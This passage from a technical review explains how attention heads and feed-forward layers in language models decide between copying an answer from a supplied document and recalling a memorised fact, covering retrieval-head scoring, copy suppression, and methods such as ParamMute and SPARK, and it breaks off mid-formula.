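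The set of heads that copy also varies a lot from one token to the next, which a fixed list doesn't show. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, checked which heads met the copying criterion at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 13 heads met it at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at some point. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list. This comparison was somewhat unequal, because the researchers first let the model produce each token and then masked exactly the heads that had attended to it. Still, heads with a low average score evidently matter for some tokens.

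### What strict copying misses

People often want an answer that rephrases the document or combines several passages. A head that helps produce such an answer may never attend to the exact token the model is about to write. Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads with broader abilities in a 13-billion-parameter model, including one that attended to the corresponding word in another language when the model was translating a sentence.

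Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of copying head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In their example, a model may split the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". *Token induction heads* attend to the next piece and copy it. *Concept induction heads* attend to the end of the word, where the model has gathered the whole word's meaning. A concept head that attends to "wing" while the model writes "w" would get no credit under the rule of Wu and colleagues, even if it supplied the word.

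Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind of head. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without its concept heads, it became worse at translation and synonyms but copied as well as before. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a short Python program in a different form while preserving its meaning. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. A system that must quote its documents exactly presumably needs the token heads, while one that summarizes them could depend more on the concept heads.

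The task also affects which heads score highly. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on several tasks with long texts. They compared the heads' retrieval scores across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same pattern. The similarity between two question-answering tasks was 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral. In another task, the model had to find documents that supported a statement, often in different words. The scores for attending to the supporting passages had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.28 with the scores from the other measurements. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because a head got full credit for matching a single token in the supporting passages.

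Zhao and colleagues also found that the same retrieval heads can work less well in one model than in another. After training on an artificial lookup task, Llama-3 scored 0.48 on questions about real documents, whereas a copy trained on real documents scored 0.82. The two models shared many retrieval heads. When the researchers patched the activations of these shared heads from the better model into the worse one, the worse model's score rose to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when they patched random heads. One explanation is that earlier layers in the worse model had sent the heads less suitable input.

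### Choosing heads by their attention to relevant text

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. They gave the model a set of documents followed by a question, and measured how much attention each head paid from the question to the documents that were relevant to it:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{d \in D^*} A_h^{t \to d}$$

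Here $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant documents, and $A_h^{t \to d}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from question token $t$ to document token $d$. If a question has two tokens, and a head puts 0.5 of the first token's attention and 0.3 of the second's on the relevant documents, it scores 0.4. The researchers average this score over a set of questions and select the heads with the highest averages, which they call *query-focused retrieval heads*. The method requires labels for the relevant documents but not for the answers, and 70 examples were enough.

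In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads they found were also among the top 32 under the copying score. Masking the heads they found caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking those picked by the copying score did much less harm, even though that score was designed for this test.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads for retrieval, ranking passages by how much attention they received from the question. The table shows the share of relevant passages this method found on LongMemEval, a test with long chat histories. Results use 16 heads unless marked "all".

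| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Original retrieval heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused retrieval heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

More realistic examples explain only part of the improvement. Even when Zhang and colleagues selected heads with needle tests, the new score raised the result from 81.5% to 83.4% in Llama and from 70.7% to 79.7% in Qwen. Giving Llama only the passages the heads ranked highest, instead of the whole text, improved its answers by more than 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, a test of claims about books. *DySCO* (2026), a later method for generating text from long contexts, uses these heads because they work well across different tasks.

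But a model can find the relevant passage and still answer incorrectly. On CLIPPER, the attention heads of the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct placed 94.6% of the relevant passages in the top five, close to the 98.2% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Given those passages, the small model got 24.4% of the answers right and the large one 74.1%.

### Separating heads that read the question from heads that fetch the answer

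An attention weight shows where a head attended, but not whether this affected the answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) therefore used a method that works backward through the network from the answer's logit and divides credit, which they call *relevance*, among the components that contributed to it. They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.

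The researchers measured each head's average relevance in two situations. In the first, the model had a document from NQ-Swap with a false answer, and they traced the logit of that answer. In the second, the model had no document, and they traced the logit of the correct answer on questions the model answered correctly from memory. They subtracted the second average from the first, then labeled the 100 heads with the highest differences *in-context heads* and the 100 with the lowest *parametric heads*. Because they fixed the size of each group, the labels mark the two ends of a continuous range, and they note that some heads in between had no exclusive role.

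Ablation supported the distinction. In Llama-3.1, removing 20 heads of the relevant type reduced the share of correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had little effect. The heads were identified using NQ-Swap, but removing them also hurt performance on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. When the model had a document, removing 20 in-context heads hurt performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' attention score.

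Removing parametric heads had little effect when a document was available, and made the model slightly more likely to give the document's false answer. Removing in-context heads made the model more likely to return to its memorized answer, but it didn't always do so. For example, when a document said that Jacques Cousteau wrote "Knockin' on Heaven's Door", Llama-3.1 named him as the writer. Without its in-context heads, it wrote a confused sentence about the author of the lyrics instead of naming Bob Dylan.

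Removing in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no document, so Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question. To check, they measured how much relevance flowed through each head's attention to the question and how much through its attention to the answer in the document. They called the heads that ranked highest for the question *task heads*, and reused the name *retrieval heads* for those that ranked highest for the answer.

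In one example, a document states that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and the model is asked what he has worked as. Task heads would represent that the question is about Tyson's occupation, and retrieval heads would copy "firefighter" from the document. Relevance for the question peaked in the middle layers and relevance for the answer peaked in later ones, which fits the model identifying what information is required before copying it.

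The researchers tested each type of head on short biographies of 4,255 people:

- They recorded the output of 40 task heads on a question, such as where someone was born, and inserted it while the model was reading another person's biography with no question attached. Llama-3.1 answered the missing question correctly 95% of the time, compared with 18% for random heads.
- They recorded the output of 50 parametric heads on a statement about one person and inserted it into a question about someone else. Llama-3.1 then gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% for random heads.
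- They hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased the attention of 40 retrieval heads to it. Llama-3.1 copied the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% for random heads.

Mistral and Gemma gave similar results. The evidence is strong for task heads and weaker for parametric heads, perhaps because feed-forward layers hold much of a model's stored information about a person. In the last test, the researchers chose where the retrieval heads should attend, so the result shows that these heads can copy whatever they attend to, but not that they can find the right text unaided. The task heads identified for question answering did not work for translation, so Kahardipraja and colleagues had to identify a separate set of 15 heads for it.

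Finally, they used the retrieval heads to trace an answer to its source. They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position to measure how strongly the head promotes the token the model is about to write. A linear probe then used these measures to classify the token as coming from the document or from memory. It scored between 94% and 98% in the three models, on a scale where 50% is chance. To locate the source, they averaged the heads' attention to each position in the document, giving more weight to heads that promoted the token strongly, and chose the position with the highest average. This position was correct in 97% of cases for Llama-3.1, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma. Tracing relevance backward did better, at 96% to 99%, but needs an extra pass through the network.

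These figures make the method attractive for detecting answers that don't come from the supplied text. However, the researchers trained the probe on documents with false answers, which contradict the model's memory. When a document and the model's memory support the same answer, retrieval heads may promote a token that the model would have written anyway, and the correct label is harder to determine.

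## How attention heads compete when context and memory disagree

The heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues labeled in-context and parametric were the two ends of a continuous range. Earlier studies had suggested two distinct groups of attention heads, one pushing the model towards the context answer and the other towards the memory answer, with the stronger group determining the output. If so, a developer could choose the source by strengthening or weakening one group. Researchers disagree about how accurate this account is, and about whether a "memory head" adds the memorized fact to the output or only stops the model from copying the context.

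### One head in a test on capital cities

Yu and colleagues gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", asked for the capital of Poland, and checked whether the answer contained London or Warsaw. Across the World Capitals dataset, Pythia-1.4b gave the city from the context 26% of the time and the memorized city 43% of the time. When it gave neither, it had usually repeated the country's name.

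The choice depended partly on the training data, which are public for the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared in the data, the more often the model gave the memorized capital. The model was also less likely to give the city named in the context if that city appeared often in the data, so a false statement naming Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, overrode the memorized answer more often than one naming Beijing. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

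To find the heads responsible, the researchers took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b had answered with the city from the context and 100 that it had answered with the memorized city. The heads' direct logit attribution scores varied across prompts, but a few heads consistently favored the same side. They then multiplied the output of each of these heads by a factor $\alpha$ and kept the head that changed the most answers in each direction. Their memory head was head 7 in layer 15 (L15H7).

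Setting $\alpha = -0.7$ produced the most context answers. A negative factor goes further than removing the head because it reverses whatever the head adds. If L15H7 normally raised Warsaw's logit, it now lowered it. On the full set of prompts, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. The effect of word frequency also disappeared.

Pushing the model towards answers from memory was much harder. Turning up L15H7 raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, since feed-forward layers hold much of the factual information.

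L15H7 was also less general than the name "memory head" implies. When the same settings were applied to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer context answers, fewer memory answers and more invalid ones. The head's weights mostly affected geographical words, such as names of countries and nationalities. With a different sample of prompts, the search found another head, L11H11, which had a similar effect on capitals but no recognizable theme in its weights. One head can therefore have a large influence on one type of question, but it may not be the only one that can.

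### Following the contest through GPT-2

Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small preferred the context answer in 96% of these prompts and Pythia-6.9B in about 70%. The models preferred the memory answer more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, and Pythia-6.9B did so almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs.

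They used the logit lens to find where each answer had the highest logit. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the memory answer (Apple) was highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the context answer was highest at the word "Google" itself. In later layers both were highest at the last position, where the context answer's logit began to exceed the memory answer's after the fifth layer. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. But in Pythia-6.9B, the memory answer was not especially strong at the subject in any layer, and was stronger at the words "was developed by" in the first sentence.

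Attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the gap between the context answer and the memory answer, and a few heads accounted for much of it. In GPT-2 small, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 pushed strongly toward the context answer. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of attention's contribution toward the memory answer. The numbering starts at zero, so L11 is the last layer. Removing both heads cut the share of memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

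The memory heads L10H7 and L11H10 attended mainly to "Google", as the context heads did, even though Geva and colleagues found that the model gathers facts at the subject. These two heads helped Apple gain on Google by suppressing Google. They lowered Google's logit more than any other heads in the network, and added less to Apple's than the average for their layers.

Ortu and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the attention from the last position to the false word after the softmax step, which left the head's other attention weights unchanged. With a factor of 5 in L10H7 and L11H10, the share of prompts in which GPT-2 small ranked the memory answer above the false word rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same in three heads of Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. It seems odd that a model would recall the truth more often when some of its heads attend more to the false word.

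### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained L10H7's behavior on ordinary web text. In its example, "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because it is already in the text. L10H7's query matches this prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love". Its output then lowers the logit of "love", which lets the right word, "war", become the top prediction.

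The evidence comes partly from the weights of L10H7. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the token is the model's current prediction, the earlier token that the head matches most strongly with it is the same token. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. With everything else the head does removed, these two operations still accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

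It is unclear why such a head develops, but it may correct overconfident copying. GPT-2 small was slightly overconfident with the head in place and became underconfident when McDougall and colleagues removed the head's direct effect. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there in the same detail.

In the iPhone prompt, L10H7 would lower Google's logit because the model is about to repeat a word from the prompt. It would do the same if that word were the correct answer, since this mechanism doesn't check statements against memory.

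Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a head that copies "Google", the model predicts "Google" less strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress and the final logits change less than the copying head's own contribution would suggest. This is *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network compensate for the loss of an earlier one. McDougall and colleagues measured it with sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives the other a bottle of milk. After they removed the heads that copy the recipient's name, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation. The two suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is missing, L11H10 has more to suppress and suppresses it more strongly.

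### Do memory heads recall anything?

A head that raises the logit of the memory answer and a head that lowers the logit of the context answer can get the same attribution score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context answer London has a logit of 5, the memory answer Paris has 3, and the word "the" has 4. A head that adds 3 to Paris raises it to 6, so the model answers Paris, while a head that subtracts 3 from London lowers it to 2, so the model answers "the". Both heads change the gap between London and Paris from +2 to −1, so a score based on that gap is the same for both. Checking the model's answers can distinguish them, because suppressing London makes the model answer Paris only if Paris was already the runner-up.

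Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two explanations on the heads that Ortu and colleagues had amplified. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, so that context and memory agreed, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying the heads should have done little harm if they suppressed only statements that the model considers false, but the share of correct answers fell steadily as the amplification factor increased. In GPT-2 small it was below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also", as expected if the heads had suppressed the right answer without promoting another.

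The second test separated prompts by whether the subject contains the true answer, as "Apple A5" does when the question is who developed it. This is the case for 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Much of the apparent recall from memory was probably the model copying another word in the prompt once the heads had suppressed the false answer.

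Pythia-6.9B did better. Only 28.6% of its prompts contained the answer, and the results differed much less between prompts with the answer and prompts without it. On prompts without the answer, amplifying the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This suggests that a larger model more often ranks the memorized fact second, but not that the heads supplied the fact.

Campregher and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress copying in general, which seems right for the two models they tested. Amplifying random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small by up to a factor of 10 mostly left the context answer in place, so the effect is specific to these heads. However, they changed only the attention to the answer word in the first sentence, so the experiment would not show whether the same heads also extract some information from the subject. For GPT-2 small, the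 low scores that the two heads gave to the true answer make that unlikely.

Suppression matters most when the model copies heavily from the context, and how much it copies depends on the prompt's wording. Campregher and colleagues changed the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and left the second unchanged. The number of memory answers from GPT-2 small rose from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000 without any intervention, and from 5,032 to 7,651 with the heads amplified by a factor of 5. Dotsinski and colleagues likewise found that the logit of the context answer fell markedly when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question. Both results support the suspicion that the original prompts largely test pattern completion by induction heads.

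The role of L15H7, the memory head from the capitals test, is less clear. When Yu and colleagues reversed it, the number of answers beginning with "The capital of" and the name of the country rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 went on to give the context city. The model had started to copy the sentence from the prompt, as expected if the head normally suppresses copying. But reversing a head that recalls capitals would also favor the context city, by lowering the memorized city's score. The geographical theme in the head's weights doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it shows which words the head affects but not whether it raises or lowers their scores in a given prompt.

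Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads do recall facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that L9H8 in GPT-2 small produced some capital cities even when its only input was the basic vector for a country's name, before other layers had added anything. The term "memory head" therefore covers at least two kinds of head, those that recall facts and those that suppress copying. Amplifying a head that recalls capitals might bring back a forgotten capital, but amplifying a copy suppressor will also damage answers that the model should have copied.

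### Heads that change sides

A head's effect on an answer may depend on the prompt, even when that effect is clear. In GPT-2 small, L10H0 was one of the four heads that most strongly favored the context answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* found that it also helps the model recall capitals when there is no conflict, by carrying the country's name to the last position. The head seems to move information in general, and whether it helps context or memory depends on what it attends to.

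A head's effect can also depend on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favored the context answer when the answer was a place and the memory answer when it was a language. It had little effect for organizations. Its average effect across the dataset was close to zero, so ranking heads by average effect would have missed it, even though its effect on individual prompts was often large. L18H10 also favored context in some categories and memory in others. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength across categories, but each always favored the same source.

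This could mean that heads become more specialized by topic as models grow, but two models from different families are not enough to establish a trend. Dotsinski and colleagues found much less division of labor between context and memory heads in the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, contributed heavily to the context answer, while many heads each contributed a little to the memory answer. They also found that amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small did not work for topics that were rare in the original dataset, in which more than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers.

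Li and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that heads have fixed roles. They compared the same heads in Gemma-2b under two kinds of conflict. They first removed heads one at a time when a single false sentence named the wrong capital. Then they used prompts containing a coherent false passage and individually removed the four heads whose removal had most increased the probability of the context answer in the first test. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

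| Head removed | Context answer, one sentence | Memory answer, one sentence | Context answer, passage | Memory answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| L15H6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| L9H3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| L13H5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

Removing head L9H3 or L13H5 shifted the model toward the context answer after a false sentence and toward the memory answer after a false passage. The two shifts were about equally large, so the reversal isn't just a weak effect fluctuating around zero.

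Li and colleagues confusingly call all four of these context heads. Removing a head that promotes the context answer should make that answer less likely, but in the one-sentence test it became more likely. By the usual definition, these heads would be memory heads in that test. The finding that two of the four reverse does not depend on the label.

Removing several heads together also gave inconsistent results. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal made the memory answer more likely, then removed them in groups while the prompt contained a false passage. The probability of the memory answer rose from 3% in the original model to 12% with one head removed and 24% with three, but fell to 14% with ten, probably because removing early heads changed what the later ones did.

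### Why one head might serve both sources

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect heads with two roles. They analyzed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It has to learn both to recall a fact about a subject and to copy by induction after a repeated trigger word.

They showed that a model of this kind can do both tasks perfectly by using its second head for both. At the last position, this head attends to the token it should copy with a strength $C_1$ and to the subject with a strength $C_2$. Its output weights reproduce the copied token with strength $C_3$ and turn the subject into the memorized answer with strength $C_4$. The two tasks don't interfere in training, because each training example contains only one of them. A knowledge conflict puts both into the same prompt, and the model then gives the memory answer if

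$$e^{C_2}\, C_4 > e^{C_1}\, C_3$$

and the context answer otherwise. The exponentials come from the softmax step in attention. For example, if $C_1 = 2$ and the other three values are 1, the memory side comes to 2.7 and the context side to 7.4, so the model copies. If $C_4$ is 3 instead, the memory side comes to 8.2 and the model recalls the fact. A fact that appeared often in training would plausibly have a larger $C_4$, which fits the frequency effect in the capitals test.

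The same model shows how a head could change roles. Like other induction heads, the second head depends on an earlier head, in this case the first, to find the token to copy. Without the first head, it can no longer copy and becomes purely a recall head, so classifying it as a context head based on the intact model would now be wrong.

Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce a dual-purpose head, but they assumed that the first layer had already learned its part and replaced the softmax in attention with a linear rule. Their proof makes such heads plausible, but doesn't show that L9H3 or L13H5 in Gemma-2b works this way.

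Another possibility is that these heads always perform the same operation and only its consequences change. For example, L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses repetition whether the repeated word is true or false, so it favors the memorized answer after a false statement and works against the correct answer after a true one. Ablation can't separate a change in what a head does from a change in how the rest of the network responds.

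The labels "context head" and "memory head" therefore seem to describe a head's effect on a particular set of prompts rather than a permanent property of the head. They can still be useful, because some effects carry over to new prompts. L8H0 and L15H6 kept their direction in both Gemma-2b tests, and the in-context heads of Kahardipraja and colleagues also mattered on a second dataset. But a control method like PH3, which removes heads according to their labels, can fail when the type of conflict changes. JuICE, the method of Li and colleagues, therefore uses only heads that pass a check on several types of conflict. What a head does, such as copying a token or suppressing a repetition, is probably a better guide to its behavior on new prompts than the source it favored in one test.

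### Conflicts between an image and memory

Models that take images as well as text face a similar conflict when a picture contradicts common knowledge. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B scenes such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence about what the wolf was howling at. They increased attention to the text in 20 heads that favored answers like "moon" and reduced attention to the image in 20 heads that favored answers like "sun". Memory answers rose to as much as 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma3, while the reverse change lowered them to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color the object was in the picture or what color it usually is. In five models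 from three families, only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads markedly influenced the choice. Removing the heads that promoted the chosen answer flipped 68% to 96% of the answers from memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers from the image. These models seem to answer from the image by default and to need a few additional heads to answer from memory. However, the two questions are worded differently, so some of these heads may respond to a word like "usually" rather than resolve the conflict.

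## How feed-forward layers and single neurons shift the balance

Later feed-forward layers can change the prediction even after attention heads have carried the context answer to the last position. In the French prompt, London might lead halfway through the network and then lose to Paris. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) looked for this pattern in 500 knowledge conflicts from Natural Questions. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer under the logit lens but was not the final prediction. In 128 of these, it led until the last layer.

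Ma and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers overwrite the context with memorized facts. But their evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads the whole residual stream, so attention in the same layers could also be responsible. Switching the feed-forward layers off provides better evidence.

### ParamMute: finding the layers and switching them off

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model each question five times without a document and kept its most frequent answer if it appeared at least three times. Two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, then compared this answer with a document that contained the correct one. If both found a conflict, the answer counted as unfaithful.

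For each answer, the researchers measured the share of neurons in each feed-forward layer that were active, meaning that their activation was above zero:

$$R^l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i^l}{d}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $n_i^l$ the number of active neurons in layer $l$ at token $i$, and $d$ the number of neurons in the layer. If 40% of a layer's neurons are active at one token and 60% at the next, the ratio for the two-token answer is 0.5.

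Most layers had similar ratios for faithful and unfaithful answers, but a group of middle-to-late layers was more active for the unfaithful ones. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the same pattern, typically in layers 60% to 85% of the way through the network. Huang and colleagues selected the eight layers with the largest gap.

Both groups of answers in this comparison came from the model's memory, and they differed in whether that memory matched the document. The extra activity might therefore indicate that the model has the fact wrong, rather than that its memory is overriding the document.

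Huang and colleagues suppressed the selected layers by multiplying their neurons' activations by a factor $\lambda$. They mostly used $\lambda = 0$, which removes the entire feed-forward output of eight of the model's 32 layers. This made the unfaithful answers less likely, as expected if the layers help to produce them. The effect on the faithful answers is unclear because the researchers contradict themselves, reporting both that suppression made these answers more likely and that it made them slightly less likely.

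They then trained the suppressed model on 32,580 questions with documents, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone. One part of the training objective rewards the correct answer $y$ when the model has both the question $q$ and the document $c$. The other penalizes the model if the document doesn't help enough:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\bigr)$$

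With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty disappears once the document makes the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. During training, $\gamma$ rises to 5, which raises the required ratio to about 148. A model can also reach this ratio by getting worse at answering without a document, and the trained model did become much less confident in correct answers when it had no document.

### How much of the improvement comes from suppression

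Huang and colleagues turned the conflicting answers into a benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, which draws on six existing question sets. The conflicts are more natural than those in most tests because the memorized answer is the model's own mistake and the document is right. They also used ConFiQA, in which the documents contain invented facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the document or the model's memory, averaged equally across subsets. KAFT is a fine-tuning method that adds documents with false facts to the training data. DDR trains a model to prefer its more accurate answers over its less accurate ones.

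| Method (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | CoFaithfulQA: context | CoFaithfulQA: memory | ConFiQA: context | ConFiQA: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| DDR | 69.5 | 6.9 | 67.5 | 10.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

ParamMute gave the fewest memory answers on both benchmarks, but its lead over other kinds of training was small, and KAFT gave more context answers on ConFiQA. Another method took less compute. It presented the document as something Bob said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This cut memory answers on CoFaithfulQA to 7.9%, but it also cut context answers to 55.6%.

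Each of ParamMute's two parts, suppression and training, achieved most of the improvement on CoFaithfulQA by itself. Suppression alone produced 68.6% context answers and 6.3% memory answers, while training alone produced 69.5% and 7.0%. Adding suppression to training reduced memory answers by only 0.8 percentage points.

Suppressing the selected feed-forward layers worked somewhat better than two alternatives. Suppressing random feed-forward layers gave 67.7% context answers and 7.2% memory answers, while suppressing attention in the original eight layers gave 68.4% and 6.8%. The differences are too small to establish that memory enters the answer mainly through the selected feed-forward layers.

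The full method also worked in eight other Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without it, larger models tended to give more answers from memory, with a rate of up to 15.3% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The method brought the rate to between 6.1% and 6.7% in every model.

Huang and colleagues examined 50 of ParamMute's errors and found 11 in which the model still answered from memory, often for dates, counts or names. When they asked these 11 questions five more times, the model repeated the same wrong answer every time for eight of them. This would be expected if models have several paths to the same fact, since switching off eight layers would then leave some paths intact.

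### What suppression costs

The main objection to this approach is that feed-forward layers do more than supply unwanted facts. Huang and colleagues tested whether suppression hurts performance on tasks without retrieved documents. They trained ParamMute with full suppression and then varied $\lambda$ when running the model.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParamMute, λ = 0 | ParamMute, λ = 0.5 | ParamMute, λ = 1 |
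|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.1 | 9.9 | 54.4 | 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 50.9 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |

Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that suppression blocks stored knowledge. That explanation doesn't fit GSM8K very well, because its word problems already contain the facts needed to solve them. The model seems to have lost some of its ability to calculate or reason step by step.

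Setting $\lambda$ back to 1 restores the score, so a developer could suppress the layers only when the model has a document. But this wouldn't help with tasks that require both the document and arithmetic, such as adding up figures from a financial report.

Some evidence suggests that strong feed-forward activity can also be a good sign. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied reports in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cited numbered sources. They measured the size of the vector that each feed-forward layer added as the model wrote a source's number. These vectors were larger for correct citations than for citations to sources that did not support the claim. This result doesn't refute ParamMute, because *FACTUM* studied citation rather than question answering and measured vector size rather than the share of active neurons. But it suggests that feed-forward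 activity in general is a poor measure of how far memory has overridden a document.

### Adjusting the layers for each input

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, a later paper that shares ParamMute's first author, argue that fixed suppression can harm general abilities. Their method multiplies the output of every feed-forward layer by a factor that depends on the layer's current input $h$:

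$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The factor starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. It can range from 0 to 2, so the method can strengthen a layer as well as weaken it. Reinforcement learning trains only $w$ and $b$ for each layer, rewarding answers that match the reference answer and have the right format.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on six question sets with documents rose from 56.0 to 67.0, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.2 points. Full fine-tuning raised the average slightly less and lowered the MMLU score by 5.1 points. In Qwen3-8B, however, the average rose only from 75.1 to 75.9.

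The improvement depended on adjusting the factors to each input. On three of the question sets, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 without intervention, 60.2 with trained factors that were the same for every input, and 69.1 with the full method. But the model also reached 65.2 when the training rewarded only the format, so more than half of the full method's improvement may have little to do with memory or context.

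Other methods require no training. Ma and colleagues run the model with and without the document to estimate which token the document supports. They then remove the part of each feed-forward layer's output that lowers that token's logit. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 60.7% to 79.3%. Context-aware decoding, which makes a similar comparison but changes only the final output, reached 80.1%, so correcting the layers had no advantage in this case.

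*IRCAN* (2024) works at a finer scale by strengthening individual neurons that respond to the context. Its evaluation on six benchmarks found little harm to general abilities. Both methods did worse when Li, Huang and colleagues tested them against their own method. On the six question sets, Qwen3-8B averaged 75.1 unmodified, 74.1 with IRCAN and 61.0 with CoRect. With Qwen3-1.7B, CoRect raised the average from 56.0 to 60.8, but IRCAN lowered it to 45.1. Researchers may not tune a competing method as carefully as their own, but gains that vary this much between models are hard to rely on.

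### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer affect the output without favoring any particular answer. Researchers call them *entropy neurons*. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

These neurons act through the final normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. Leaving out constant terms, the logit of token $t$ is

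$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x}{s(x)}$$

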